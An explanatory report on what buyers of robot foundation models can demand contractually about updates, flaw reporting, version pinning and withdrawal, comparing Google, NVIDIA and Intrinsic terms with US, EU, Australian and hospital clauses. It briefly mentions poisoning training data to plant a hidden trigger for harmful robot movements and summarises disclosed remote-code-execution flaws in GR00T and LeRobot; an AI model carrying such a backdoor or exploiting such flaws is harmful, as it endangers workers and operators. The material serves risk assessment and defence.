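# Contractual safety update obligations when buying foundation models for robots

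## How a robot comes to depend on a model bought from another firm

A contractual safety update obligation is a seller's promise, in a purchase or licence contract, to keep a product safe after delivery. When the product is an AI model that controls a robot, the promise can cover watching for flaws, reporting them, repairing them by a deadline, testing each new version, and keeping the old version available while the buyer checks the new one. Buyers of ordinary industrial robots have less reason to ask for all this, because such a robot follows a path that an engineer programmed, and the path stays the same unless somebody reprograms it. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on robot security, places these machines in a first generation, followed by robots that plan from explicit mathematical models of their bodies and surroundings, and then by robots with a foundation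 model at the centre.

A robot foundation model is a large model that a firm trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many robots and tasks. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No engineer wrote that behaviour as rules, so the main way to learn what a robot will do with a wet cardboard box is to run the model and watch. Training a model also takes more data than most robot operators could gather, so most buy one from another firm. The chip maker NVIDIA (2026), for example, used 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work to train its GR00T N1.7 model.

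### Models that move and models that plan

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot foundation model that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe its usual build. A visual encoder turns the images into numbers. A language model combines them with the instruction and, in many systems, with the current position of the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into motor commands. They write the whole as a probability,

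$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the robot has observed so far, $l$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A model update changes $\theta$. The same shelf and the same instruction can then produce a different movement, although nobody has touched the robot.

An embodied reasoning model interprets scenes and plans steps but leaves movement to other software. Google's current one, Gemini Robotics ER 2, accepts text, images, video and audio and, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, outputs only text. Hansen and Xu (2026) explain in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that developers declare a VLA or a navigation program as a "tool" that the model may call. In their demonstration, the model directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, through Spot's own controls to fetch a snack. A planning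 model that misjudges a task's progress can start the next step too early. In Google's test, ER 2 correctly sorted video frames into five levels of task progress 57.4 percent of the time.

One robot may need both an embodied reasoning model and a vision-language-action (VLA) model. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 picks metal brackets out of a bin and places them in containers in the order the line needs them. 宋 (2026) reports in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* that the embodied reasoning model tracks the job while the VLA moves the arms and hands. The robot succeeded in 96 percent of attempts, but the partners did not disclose the number of attempts. Either model could cause a bracket to end up in the wrong slot, and the vendor can replace one model without replacing the other.

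The harm a bad model output can do depends on what checks it before it reaches the motors. A safety function is a part of the machine whose failure directly raises the risk of injury, such as a protective stop, which halts the robot when a person comes too close. Ando argues in *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics* that a VLA's output should count as a proposal that other software can reject, and that controllers on the robot itself should keep the final power to stop the robot. In a robot built that way, changing the model does not change the protective stop. Vendors are also moving toward having the model itself stop the robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents ER 2 as able to notice people nearby and bring the robot to a safe stop. If a site relies on that ability for protection, every model update also updates a safety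 function.

### Fine-tuning a base model

The model as the vendor ships it is the base model. Vendors usually train it in stages, first on images and text from the internet, then on robot demonstrations: recordings of what the robot saw and what it did, often with a person steering it remotely. The largest collection that Li and colleagues describe holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Training on them minimises

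$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$$

summed over the recordings. The penalty is large wherever the model gave a low probability to the action in the recording, so training pushes the weights toward imitation.

Fine-tuning repeats that last stage with the buyer's own recordings. For GR00T N1.7, the buyer describes its robot's cameras and joints in a configuration file, supplies demonstrations in a standard format and runs a training script that produces a new set of weights. The amount of work varies. Parada reports that Google DeepMind adapted its smaller VLA, which runs on the robot's own computer, to new two-armed robots in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. Apptronik's chief executive says the Mercedes-Benz task took a few weeks of further training.

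The fine-tuned model is partly the vendor's work and partly the buyer's, which makes it harder to settle who must repair it. Li and colleagues note that buyers typically leave the visual encoder frozen or nearly so, and a defect in how the base model processes images of glass or shadow can therefore appear in every customer's copy. The vendor cannot tell from tests on the base model how the copy in a particular building behaves.

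Fine-tuning also ties the buyer to one version of the base model. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, for example, has a new vision-and-language component, and its main training data changed from N1.6's few thousand hours of remotely steered robots to video of people. NVIDIA describes the move from N1.6 to N1.7 as a "drop-in swap", which is true of the configuration files and the workflow but not of the weights that a customer fine-tuned from N1.6. Someone has to repeat the fine-tuning on N1.7 and then test whether the robot still does its job.

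### Three firms and three forms of supply

The model vendor trains and supplies the model. The integrator, often the robot's maker, combines the model, robot and safety equipment into a working system. The deployer runs the robots at its site. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, these are roughly Google DeepMind, Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz, although DeepMind took part in the project directly. A deployer that buys a finished robot may have a contract only with the integrator. In that case, a vendor's promise to fix flaws helps the deployer only if the integrator has obtained that promise and passed it on.

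The running example is an invented warehouse with 40 mobile robot arms. Each arm does 500 tasks a day, such as moving an item from a shelf to a crate, for a total of 20,000. The arms run on a VLA that the integrator fine-tuned on demonstrations from the warehouse's own aisles. Each arm also has a protective stop with its own scanner, which works without the VLA. At the success rate of the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the fleet would fail 800 tasks a day. Most of these failures would probably be dropped or misplaced items that endanger no one. A few might be more serious, and identifying those is part of what the warehouse needs help with.

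The warehouse's options for dealing with its model depend first on the form in which the model is supplied. The table lists these options before any contract or licence term changes them.

| Form of supply | Who can change the model | Who can see failures | Who can refuse a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Whoever holds the copy, usually the integrator or deployer | The deployer, and the integrator if it has the logs; the vendor only if someone tells it | Whoever holds the copy |
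| Hosted service | The vendor | The vendor sees requests and replies; the deployer sees what the robot did | The vendor alone |
| Built into a robot under licence | The vendor and the robot maker, through the maker's updates | The robot maker, if the robots send it logs; the deployer sees the physical result | The robot maker; the deployer only if the robot lets it decline updates |

Downloadable weights give the buyer the most control. GR00T N1.7 is on public download sites under a commercial licence, and a warehouse that saves a copy can run it for as long as its computers last. But the warehouse doesn't receive fixes automatically, and the vendor may not know that the warehouse uses the model or that its robot arms have begun to crush bottles.

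With a hosted service, the model runs on the vendor's computers and the robot sends requests over a network. Google's embodied reasoning models show how quickly a vendor can withdraw such a model. Google opened Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to all developers on 25 September 2025 (Byrne and Xia, 2025, *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*). It released ER 1.6 on 14 April 2026 and closed ER 1.5 on 30 April, after 16 days' notice. On 30 July it released ER 2 and gave users of ER 1.6 until 31 August. On this schedule, neither old version would be available for much more than seven months.

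Both were previews, which vendors offer before a stable release. Google has listed ER 2 only as a preview too, so robot builders have had no stable version to choose. Stable models sometimes last longer, but not always. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, lasted almost 16 months. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, also general-purpose, as a stable model on 13 August 2026, and eight weeks later it began sending every request for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

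Automatic rerouting of this kind keeps a customer's software running, which is probably what the customer wants for an office chatbot but is less clearly so for a robot. According to a Google notice collected in Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, requests to Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December 2026. The interface is the same, but Google warns that Carbon may take longer on complex tasks. If a robot's planner responds late, the robot may act on a scene that has since changed. Google's rerouting notices so far cover its general models and not its robotics models, but nothing technical prevents a vendor from rerouting requests to robotics models too.

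The remaining form is a model built into a robot under a licence between the vendor and the robot maker. Google DeepMind supplies its VLAs selectively. Its product page for *Gemini Robotics 2.5* offers a waitlist and describes partnerships with hardware developers, so most deployers will get the model, if at all, inside a partner's robot. The weights may sit on a computer in the deployer's own building without the deployer having any right or means to inspect them. A new model version can arrive in the same update as a battery fix and a new menu screen. Under Ando's proposal, every proposed action would carry a record of the model version behind it, so a warehouse could at least establish which version was running when a robot dropped a crate.

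A robot can also combine these forms. An arm might run its VLA on board and call a hosted planner for each new order, so the deployer could freeze the VLA but not the planner. If the contract refers to "the model", the parties need to specify which one they mean.

### Four events after delivery

Four different things can happen to the warehouse's model after delivery, and a single clause on "updates" covers them badly.

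Some flaws are in the software around the model, such as the programs that carry camera images to the model or commands to the motors. Gong and colleagues give the example of a security package for robots into which an attacker has inserted malicious code. Engineers can repair such flaws as they would in other software, by replacing the faulty part. The model's weights don't change and the robot's arms should move as before, though a patch that crops or delays the camera image changes what the model receives.

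A flaw in the model's learned behaviour is harder to fix because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Suppose the arms grip clear plastic bottles too tightly. The vendor can retrain the base model, the integrator can add demonstrations with bottles and fine-tune again, or the warehouse can work around the problem by capping the grip force or having people handle the bottles. Retraining shifts many weights at once, so an arm that now handles bottles gently may have started to drop heavy boxes. A task or safety behaviour that worked before an update and fails after it is called a regression. Someone can also create a learned flaw deliberately by poisoning the training data so that a hidden trigger sets off a harmful movement.

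The vendor may then release a replacement model, even if nothing was wrong with the old one. Parada (2026) introduced *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November, less than four months after version 2. A buyer's main protection is version pinning, which fixes the exact model version a robot uses until the buyer agrees to change it. Buyers who have downloaded the weights can pin by doing nothing, but others need the vendor or the robot maker to cooperate.

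Finally, a vendor can withdraw a model. Google's *Gemini deprecations* separates two dates that buyers can easily confuse. Deprecation is the announcement that support has ended and that the model will be shut down later, while shutdown is when the model becomes completely unavailable. In a warehouse that uses a hosted model, shutdown stops the work that depends on it. Downloaded weights keep running after the vendor stops supporting them, with whatever flaws they had at that point.

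A model's replacement, retirement and repair tend to coincide. Google announced the replacement for ER 1.6 on the same day as the date it would shut ER 1.6 down. A vendor may also fix a flaw that a model learned in training only in its newest model, so a buyer who asked for that one fix must accept a different model to get it.

### The known flaw and the unknown one

This leaves the warehouse with a difficult choice between the old model and the new one. The old model may grip bottles too hard, but the staff know about that, and at 20,000 tasks a day they have seen most of the other things it does. The new model may handle bottles perfectly but have another fault that nobody has seen yet. If that fault appears once in 10,000 tasks, the full fleet will produce it about twice a day, but a week's trial on a single arm has roughly a 70 percent chance of never showing it.

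A duty to install every update at once would therefore expose the warehouse to untested behaviour, and a right to refuse every update could leave a dangerous flaw in place for years. Which risk is greater depends on the flaw. The warehouse can spend a month testing a fix for an arm that crushes bottles, but that is probably too long if the arm swings toward people, and it may be sensible to stop using the arm until a tested repair exists.

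Each old version a vendor keeps running costs it money for computers and staff. On 18 September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, citing capacity. It said that the models were not deprecated and would stay available "until further notice". Google gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later.

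## What vendors' standard terms offer and what public buyers ask for

A buyer that negotiates nothing gets the vendor's standard terms, which it accepts when it opens an account or downloads a model. Under these terms, vendors of robot models promise very little after delivery, and most of the safety provisions are obligations on the customer. Public buyers ask for more in the clauses they have drafted. They wrote most of these clauses for chatbots and office software, so a robot buyer can borrow the structure but will have to change much of the content.

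### Google's terms for models that control robots

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), which took effect on 23 March, bind anyone who uses Google's hosted models through the Gemini API, the connection over which a robot's software sends requests and receives replies. The "Hardware Safety" section covers models that can control robots. The customer accepts that Google has not tested these models with every make of robot and does not warrant their performance or safety, and that the models may act in an "unpredictable or unexpected manner". The customer operates its robots "completely at [its] own risk".

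The customer also agrees not to use the models for safety-critical work. Google's examples are healthcare, transportation, and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. It is unclear whether this rules out the warehouse. A planner that sends an arm to the wrong shelf may break stock, which is property damage, and a building where people work among 40 mobile arms has safety protocols. Read strictly, the clause excludes most industrial robots, but it could also be read to exclude only uses in which people's safety depends on the model. The warehouse should get Google's reading in writing before it builds anything, because a customer in breach of the terms would have a weak complaint about a faulty model.

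Even the looser reading excludes an ability that Google advertises for ER 2, stopping a robot safely when people are near. A warehouse that relied on this ability as its protective stop would be using the model for safety-critical work, against Google's instructions.

Google's terms also make customers solely responsible for what its "agentic services" do when carrying out tasks on their behalf, and forbid customers to bypass a request for human confirmation automatically. Google names its computer-control interface as one such service and does not mention robots. If a planner that operates a robot's tools also counts, the integrator could not program the robot to approve the planner's requests by itself. The terms also bar any use of the Gemini API that needs clearance from a medical device regulator, which rules out using it in surgical robots.

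Google does not promise to look for flaws in a customer's robots. It agrees not to use paying customers' requests or the model's replies to improve its products, and keeps this data for a limited time to detect breaches of its use policy and meet legal demands. It also collects error reports and performance figures, but neither would record a crushed bottle if the software ran normally. The warehouse will probably welcome the privacy, but it means Google may never learn about the bottles unless the warehouse reports them.

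The Additional Terms also set no notice period for changing or withdrawing a model, although new prices normally take effect 30 days after Google posts them.

### Google's record of withdrawing models

Google (2026) keeps a dated changelog for the Gemini API, which buyers can use to work out how much notice customers have had in practice.

| Model | Announced | Ended | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (preview) | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
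| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 (preview) | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 11 days |
| Veo 3 (video model without a preview label) | 15 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 15 days |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (stable) | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (stable) | 8 October 2026 | Requests rerouted on 8 October 2026 | None in the changelog |

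ER 1.6 lasted only 139 days. Customers who build on a preview model should expect the vendor to withdraw it, but they can't reliably tell from the label how much notice they will get. ER 1.6 had twice as much notice as Veo 3, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was a stable model.

The notice period also limits how long the warehouse can test the replacement. If the new planner causes a fault once in 10,000 tasks, a trial on a single arm has about a 45 percent chance of missing that fault in 16 days and a 20 percent chance in 32. A 16-day trial on five arms has about a 2 percent chance of missing it, but puts an eighth of the fleet on an unproven model. These figures assume that the trial begins on the day of the announcement.

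Google shut down the two robotics models without rerouting their requests, but it has rerouted requests for other general models besides Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the same day, it moved users of 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. After it shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March, that name pointed to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google also offers names that always lead to a recent model. The one for its Flash series switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January and to 3.5 Flash in May, so a customer who used that name had agreed in advance to both changes.

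For a robot, shutting a model down may be safer than rerouting its requests to a different model under the old name. The robot's software can easily detect a failed request and halt the job, whereas a substituted model may go unnoticed. A contract that forbids rerouting therefore needs to require an error message instead, and the integrator has to make sure that the robot stops safely when it receives one.

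A successor model may also require changes to the software around it. When Google replaced its general-purpose Antigravity agent on 17 September, it renamed the agent's built-in file tools and changed how the agent edits a file. Customers who ran those tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt before Google shut down the old version. Replacing a planner that directs a robot through tools could require similar changes, and the notice period would then have to allow time for rewriting software as well as testing.

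### NVIDIA's model cards and licences

NVIDIA's downloadable models stay on the customer's computers, but NVIDIA promises no more about their safety than Google does. The warnings are in the model cards, short documents that describe a model's intended uses and limits. The *Safety & Security* card for GR00T N1.6 describes the model as not tested or intended for "mission critical applications that require functional safety". Functional safety means engineering protective functions to work even when parts of the machine fail. Anyone who uses the model in such applications does so at their own risk and must add the necessary safety mechanisms. The warehouse's arms would meet that requirement fairly well, since their protective stop works without the VLA.

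NVIDIA announced GR00T N1.7 as "Factory-floor ready" and gave the commercial licence as the reason. NVIDIA's forum post *EARLY ACCESS* says the licence removes a barrier for customers who want to move from prototypes to deployment. Both statements concern legal permission to use the model commercially, and neither is evidence that anyone has shown it to be safe in a particular factory.

The cards for two models built on N1.7 show that "ready for commercial use" is not a safety rating. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) describes a model, fine-tuned on 402 demonstrations, that picks up apples with a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. NVIDIA lists it as ready for commercial use but calls for additional testing with data from the customer's own use before deployment. NVIDIA's *GR00T-H-N1.7* covers a model for surgical robots that is also listed as "ready for commercial use", although NVIDIA does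 not intend it for patient care.

The licence for N1.7 is less clear. A summary on NVIDIA's developer blog lists it as Apache 2.0, an open-source licence. In *License not Apache 2.0*, a post on the model's download site, the user hrayo712 pointed out that the code page also lists Apache 2.0 but the model card lists NVIDIA's own Open Model License Agreement, and asked which was right. The apple-picking model is under a third licence, the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement. All three licences supply the work "as is" and exclude the supplier's liability as far as the law allows, but they differ in ways that matter to a buyer who wants to keep a robot running for ten years.

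The NVIDIA Open Model License Agreement, last changed on 24 October 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025), allows NVIDIA to revise the terms to meet legal requirements, and customers must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. Customers also lose their rights if they weaken a safety guardrail in the model without replacing it with a similar one, which might happen by accident during fine-tuning. The newer Open Model Agreement, released on 2 April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), has neither clause. It grants an irrevocable licence that ends only if the customer sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model. The newer agreement is clearly better for version pinning, because a warehouse operator that has saved a copy of the model need not worry that NVIDIA will change the terms.

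Both NVIDIA licences contain an indemnity, a promise to bear someone else's legal losses. If a robot arm injures a visiting truck driver and the driver sues NVIDIA, whoever used or distributed the model under the licence must cover NVIDIA's losses. That may mean the integrator, the warehouse or both, since anyone who passes on the model must include a copy of the licence. Apache 2.0 requires an indemnity only from those who sell their own support or warranty with the software. The answer to hrayo712's question could therefore make a large financial difference after an accident.

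Neither of NVIDIA's own licences obliges it to fix a flaw or to warn people who have downloaded the model. The two N1.7 cards invite users to report security vulnerabilities and problems with model quality, but other users with the same fault may not be told about it.

### Intrinsic's 15-day deadline for the customer

Intrinsic, a robotics software firm that began inside Google's parent company, Alphabet, supplies IntrinsicOS, which runs on the computers that control robots. IntrinsicOS is an operating platform, not a foundation model, but Intrinsic's *Robot Operating Terms of Service* directly address safety updates, and the deadline they set applies to the customer.

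Intrinsic promises advance notice of updates without saying how much. If it declares one a "Critical Update", the customer must install it within 15 days. If the customer misses that deadline, Intrinsic may suspend the customer's access until the update is installed or push the update to the robots itself. Critical updates include those that close security holes, reduce a risk of injury or property damage, or fix serious crashes and data corruption, as well as any others that Intrinsic designates as critical for continued operation and security. Each robot must contact Intrinsic's servers at least once a month, partly so that Intrinsic can check whether its software is up to date. A robot that fails to do so may stop working.

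There is a good reason for such a clause, since a customer endangers its workers if an arm might swing toward people and it leaves an available repair uninstalled for a year. But the terms set no deadline for Intrinsic to produce the repair and do not require it to supply test results. The customer gets 15 days to install an update, which may be much less than it needs if the update changes how 40 arms move. Because the last category is open-ended, the deadline can also apply to updates unrelated to injury.

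The customer must still keep written safety procedures, test its robots "at key points", respond to erratic behaviour, and revise the procedures when the equipment or software changes. So if Intrinsic pushes an update on day 16, the customer has to find out how it affected the robots and revise its procedures to match. The customer may also have to buy more capacity for testing, since the order form specifies how many machines may run IntrinsicOS, and a spare arm kept for trials would presumably count as one.

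A buyer who accepts the principle could still ask for changes, such as starting the 15 days when Intrinsic delivers its test results, or limiting the deadline to security holes and risks of injury. The buyer should normally prefer suspension to a forced update, because losing money on a halted robot is better than risking an injury from untested software. Some buyers will also want the option to take the affected arms out of service and keep the rest working.

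Intrinsic's terms also determine what a deployer can get when it buys through an integrator. The integrator's contract with the deployer must make the integrator solely responsible for support and warranties and give the deployer no rights against Intrinsic. The deployer has to allow the critical updates and accept that Intrinsic may suspend the robots. It therefore has to meet Intrinsic's deadline even though it has no contract with Intrinsic.

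### Paid and negotiated support

The disclaimers in NVIDIA's licences apply unless the parties have agreed otherwise in writing, so a buyer can try to negotiate better terms. NVIDIA has also indicated that it will offer paid support for N1.7. It describes the current early-access release as a chance to experiment before the full commercial release. According to a copy of what appears to be NVIDIA's read-me file, support and stability guarantees are limited until then, and production deployment with "commercial support" will follow. That phrase could mean repairs to the model's learned behaviour or only help with installation, and the warehouse should find out which before relying on the offer.

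The integrator could also promise the warehouse a repair within 30 days. NVIDIA's Open Model Agreement allows a firm that passes on the model to charge for support or a warranty, as long as the firm acts in its own name and covers any resulting claims against NVIDIA. The integrator would have to be able to make the repair itself, by fine-tuning the model again or limiting what the arm may do, because NVIDIA would owe it no help.

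Google offers some models on its enterprise platform that it does not offer through the Gemini API. When it withdrew the older Veo models from the API in June, it pointed users to stable versions of Veo 3.1 on that platform. The Additional Terms do not govern direct use of Google's cloud platform, which customers use under a separate contract. Google DeepMind's partnerships with robot makers presumably rest on individual agreements too. The parties have not published those terms, so a warehouse that buys a partner's robot should ask the maker which update promises it obtained and whether it can pass them on.

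### The US government's clause

The Office of Management and Budget, which sets management rules for US federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22 on buying AI in April 2025. It covers AI in general, which can include AI in robots. It directs agencies to avoid depending on a single vendor, to provide for testing and monitoring during the contract, and to ask for notice before a vendor adds new AI features to a system the agency already uses. In December 2025, a further memorandum, M-26-04, added requirements for large language models, mostly about truthfulness and political neutrality. Both memoranda are instructions to agencies, which then have to turn them into contract terms.

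The General Services Administration (GSA), whose contracts many other agencies buy through, has written such terms in clause 552.239-7001. The clause's history shows how much a very large buyer can obtain. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for any AI capabilities and took its definition of "American AI Systems" from M-25-22. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) lists change management and performance standards among the draft's new requirements. The draft would also have overridden the seller's commercial licence terms. A federal warehouse could probably have used it when buying robots.

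Industry objected, and GSA issued a revision in June that covered only data in large language models. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision also capped what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) noted in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the revision's duties still extended to model developers and integrators who might have no contract with the government. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft and NVIDIA were among the firms that still had objections.

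GSA announced the final text on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog. It is a "class deviation", a standing exception to GSA's own purchasing regulation that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule. Its main provision on model changes is narrower than a robot buyer would want. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, or reduces the model's output accuracy or performance. The government can then test the model with automated assessments and can suspend its use at any time. If the government ends an order for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25 percent of the order's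 value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

The seven-day rule depends on the contractor recognising that a change was harmful. A vendor that retrains a model to handle bottles better may believe it has improved everything, and so fail to report that the arms have begun to drop heavy boxes. A robot buyer should ask for notice of every change to the weights and judge for itself whether the change is harmful.

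Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), another law firm's summary, adds that contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, and that the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts with a click. The override is valuable to a government buyer, but it applies only to terms that conflict with the clause, which GSA wrote to protect data. If nothing in the clause makes the vendor responsible for injuries, Google's refusal to give a safety warranty can still apply.

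Whether the clause covers a robot depends on how the agency gets the model. The clause applies to "agentic systems" and similar products in which a language model is a material feature and which receive or produce government data. A hosted planner that receives camera images from a federal warehouse seems to qualify, and its vendor handles the data, so the duties should extend to the vendor too. If the agency downloads GR00T weights instead, the images may never leave the building. NVIDIA would then probably not count as a subcontractor, which the final text defines as a firm that handles government data. NVIDIA's Bruce Andrews had argued for this approach in a comment quoted by Will: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for privacy but not for a flaw that a model learned in training, because the firm that trained the model is best able to repair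 it, whoever holds the images.

The clause probably also doesn't cover a logistics company that uses robots to store government goods, because it does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Not all firms that sell to the government are content with the final version. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found relief among people who had commented on the drafts, but also continuing worries about how the clause will work in practice.

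### European, Australian and hospital clauses

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are closer to product safety. The March 2025 version has a full form for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. The full form turns the Act's requirements into promises to the buyer, including risk management throughout the contract, record-keeping, human oversight, and suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. A supplier that has reason to think its system no longer meets the clauses must correct it immediately and inform the buyer. A robot buyer could use that wording almost unchanged, although the parties will argue over "immediately" when a correction means retraining a model. The clauses leave liability, payment and acceptance of the finished system to the rest of the contract.

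Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar at the University of Bristol, has criticised these clauses for their empty technical annexes. The clauses require an accurate and robust system, but the buyer must define those terms in an annex. This is a serious weakness for anyone hoping to copy the clauses. For the warehouse, a usable annex might allow at most one dropped item in 500 tasks, measured over 20,000 tasks on its own shelves, with clear plastic bottles making up a tenth of the items. It would also need a limit on how often an arm may enter a space reserved for people, and a way to measure it. A buyer who can't supply such numbers will probably ask the vendor for them, and the vendor has an incentive to choose numbers that its model already meets.

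Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes AI model clauses that government buyers can add to their contracts. The clauses distinguish sellers that use AI while providing another service from sellers that supply an AI system. This distinction is useful for robots because an agency that buys robot arms needs the supplier to take on update duties, while an agency that rents storage space mainly needs to know whether the provider uses such arms there and who maintains the model. GSA's clause largely doesn't cover the second case.

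Hospitals have faced a similar problem for longer, because an infusion pump may stay in use for many years after its software becomes insecure. In 2022 the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US body in which health organisations and companies cooperate on cybersecurity, published model contract language for buying medical devices. It covers the duties robot buyers care about most, such as telling customers about vulnerabilities, supplying patches and supporting the device through its working life. It applies directly to surgical robots that hospitals buy as medical devices.

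The hospital language covers "vulnerabilities", which in cybersecurity are weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. If the warehouse copied it unchanged, the vendor would have to patch a security flaw in the camera software but wouldn't have to fix an arm that grips bottles too hard. To cover the grip, the definition would have to include any model behaviour that raises the risk of injury or causes repeated damage, whether or not an attacker is involved.

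### Who can obtain better terms

The table puts GSA's clause next to the vendors' published terms because these are the documents a buyer is most likely to compare.

| Subject | Google | NVIDIA | Intrinsic | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of flaws | No promise | No promise | Advance notice of updates, with no set period | 72 hours for a material violation of the clause |
| Deadline for a fix | None | None | None for Intrinsic; the customer has 15 days to install a critical update | The government may suspend use at any time |
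| Consent to model changes | None | The customer decides whether to download a new version | None for critical updates | Notice of harmful changes within seven days |
| Retesting | Left to the customer | Left to the customer | The customer must test at key points | The government may run automated assessments |
| Exit | No set notice; 16 and 32 days for the robotics models | The customer keeps its copy | Intrinsic may suspend robots that miss an update or check-in | Contractor's decommissioning costs capped at 25 percent of the order |

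The European clauses also require the vendor to immediately correct a system that no longer conforms, and the hospital contract language also requires patches and long-term support. Neither would give the warehouse a simple right to refuse a new model, so the warehouse would have to draft that term itself.

Even the US government had to make concessions. Between March and September, GSA dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", narrowed the clause from AI in general to language models, and reduced the number of subcontractors it binds. GSA kept and strengthened its power to suspend a model, since the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with the performance problem. This power may have survived because a right to stop using a product costs the vendor less than a duty to keep an old version running. A private buyer should find this right among the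 easier terms to get, though the contract would also need to let the buyer stop paying.

A warehouse with 40 robot arms can't expect Google to keep an old planner available just for it. Mercedes-Benz is in a better position because Google DeepMind took part directly in its pilot and has an interest in the pilot's success. A robot maker that orders a model for thousands of machines may also get individual terms. Smaller buyers could agree on a shared template, as the health sector did, so that a vendor receives the same request from many customers.

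For most deployers, though, the integrator is the only firm that will negotiate. The promises it can safely make depend on what it controls. If it holds a copy of the weights, it can promise to keep the current version, repeat the fine-tuning and restore the old model when an update goes wrong. If the planner is a hosted Google model, the integrator can promise to pass on Google's notices within a day and to have a tested substitute ready. It cannot safely promise that the planner will still be available next year, and a warehouse offered that promise should ask to see the integrator's contract with Google.

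## Finding flaws and telling the buyer

An integrator can pass on a warning within a day only if the vendor sends one, and the vendor has to send one only for what the contract defines as a flaw. A robot buyer needs a wider definition than the one in the hospital contract language, covering ordinary software flaws, exploitable weaknesses in what the model has learned, and unsafe behaviour that no attacker caused. People find these flaws in different ways, and the public systems for reporting them work well only for ordinary software.

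### Software flaws in GR00T and LeRobot

NVIDIA has repaired the same two parts of GR00T's software twice. On 22 May 2025 it learned of a fault in the code that unpacks incoming data. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T TorchSerializer Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors, describes how an attacker could use the fault over a network to run code with full control of the machine. A second report that day, which became Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Isaac-GR00T secure_server Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2025), described a way around the software's login. The public record, CVE-2025-23296, followed 83 days later, on 13 August, according to *CVE-2025-23296* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. CVE is the public numbering system for software flaws.

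The Zero Day Initiative published both advisories on 20 August. The next day it told NVIDIA about faults in the same two parts. Its later advisories on these faults, one in data unpacking and one in login, describe them in the same words as the earlier advisories. The faults became CVE-2025-33183 and CVE-2025-33184. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33184* (2025) gives the publication date as 18 November, 89 days after NVIDIA was told.

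That looks like an incomplete first repair, but NVIDIA may instead have repaired GR00T N1 properly and left the same faults in N1.5. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Family Security Update Advisory* lists the first fix as a code change, or "commit", for N1, while the UAE Cyber Security Council lists the second as a different commit for N1.5. The advisories don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the warehouse would want the contract to require a vendor that fixes a flaw in one version to tell customers whether its other versions have it too.

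A flaw in LeRobot, a free robotics toolkit from the AI company Hugging Face, took longer to fix. LeRobot can run the model in one program, the policy server, and the robot's controls in another. *Async Inference*, a guide from the robot-arm maker Trossen Robotics, recommends this arrangement for slow VLAs, so an integrator could easily have chosen it for the warehouse. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the two programs accepted messages in a format that can carry executable code, without checking who had sent them. An attacker who reached the server could run commands on it, steal model files and interfere with connected robots.

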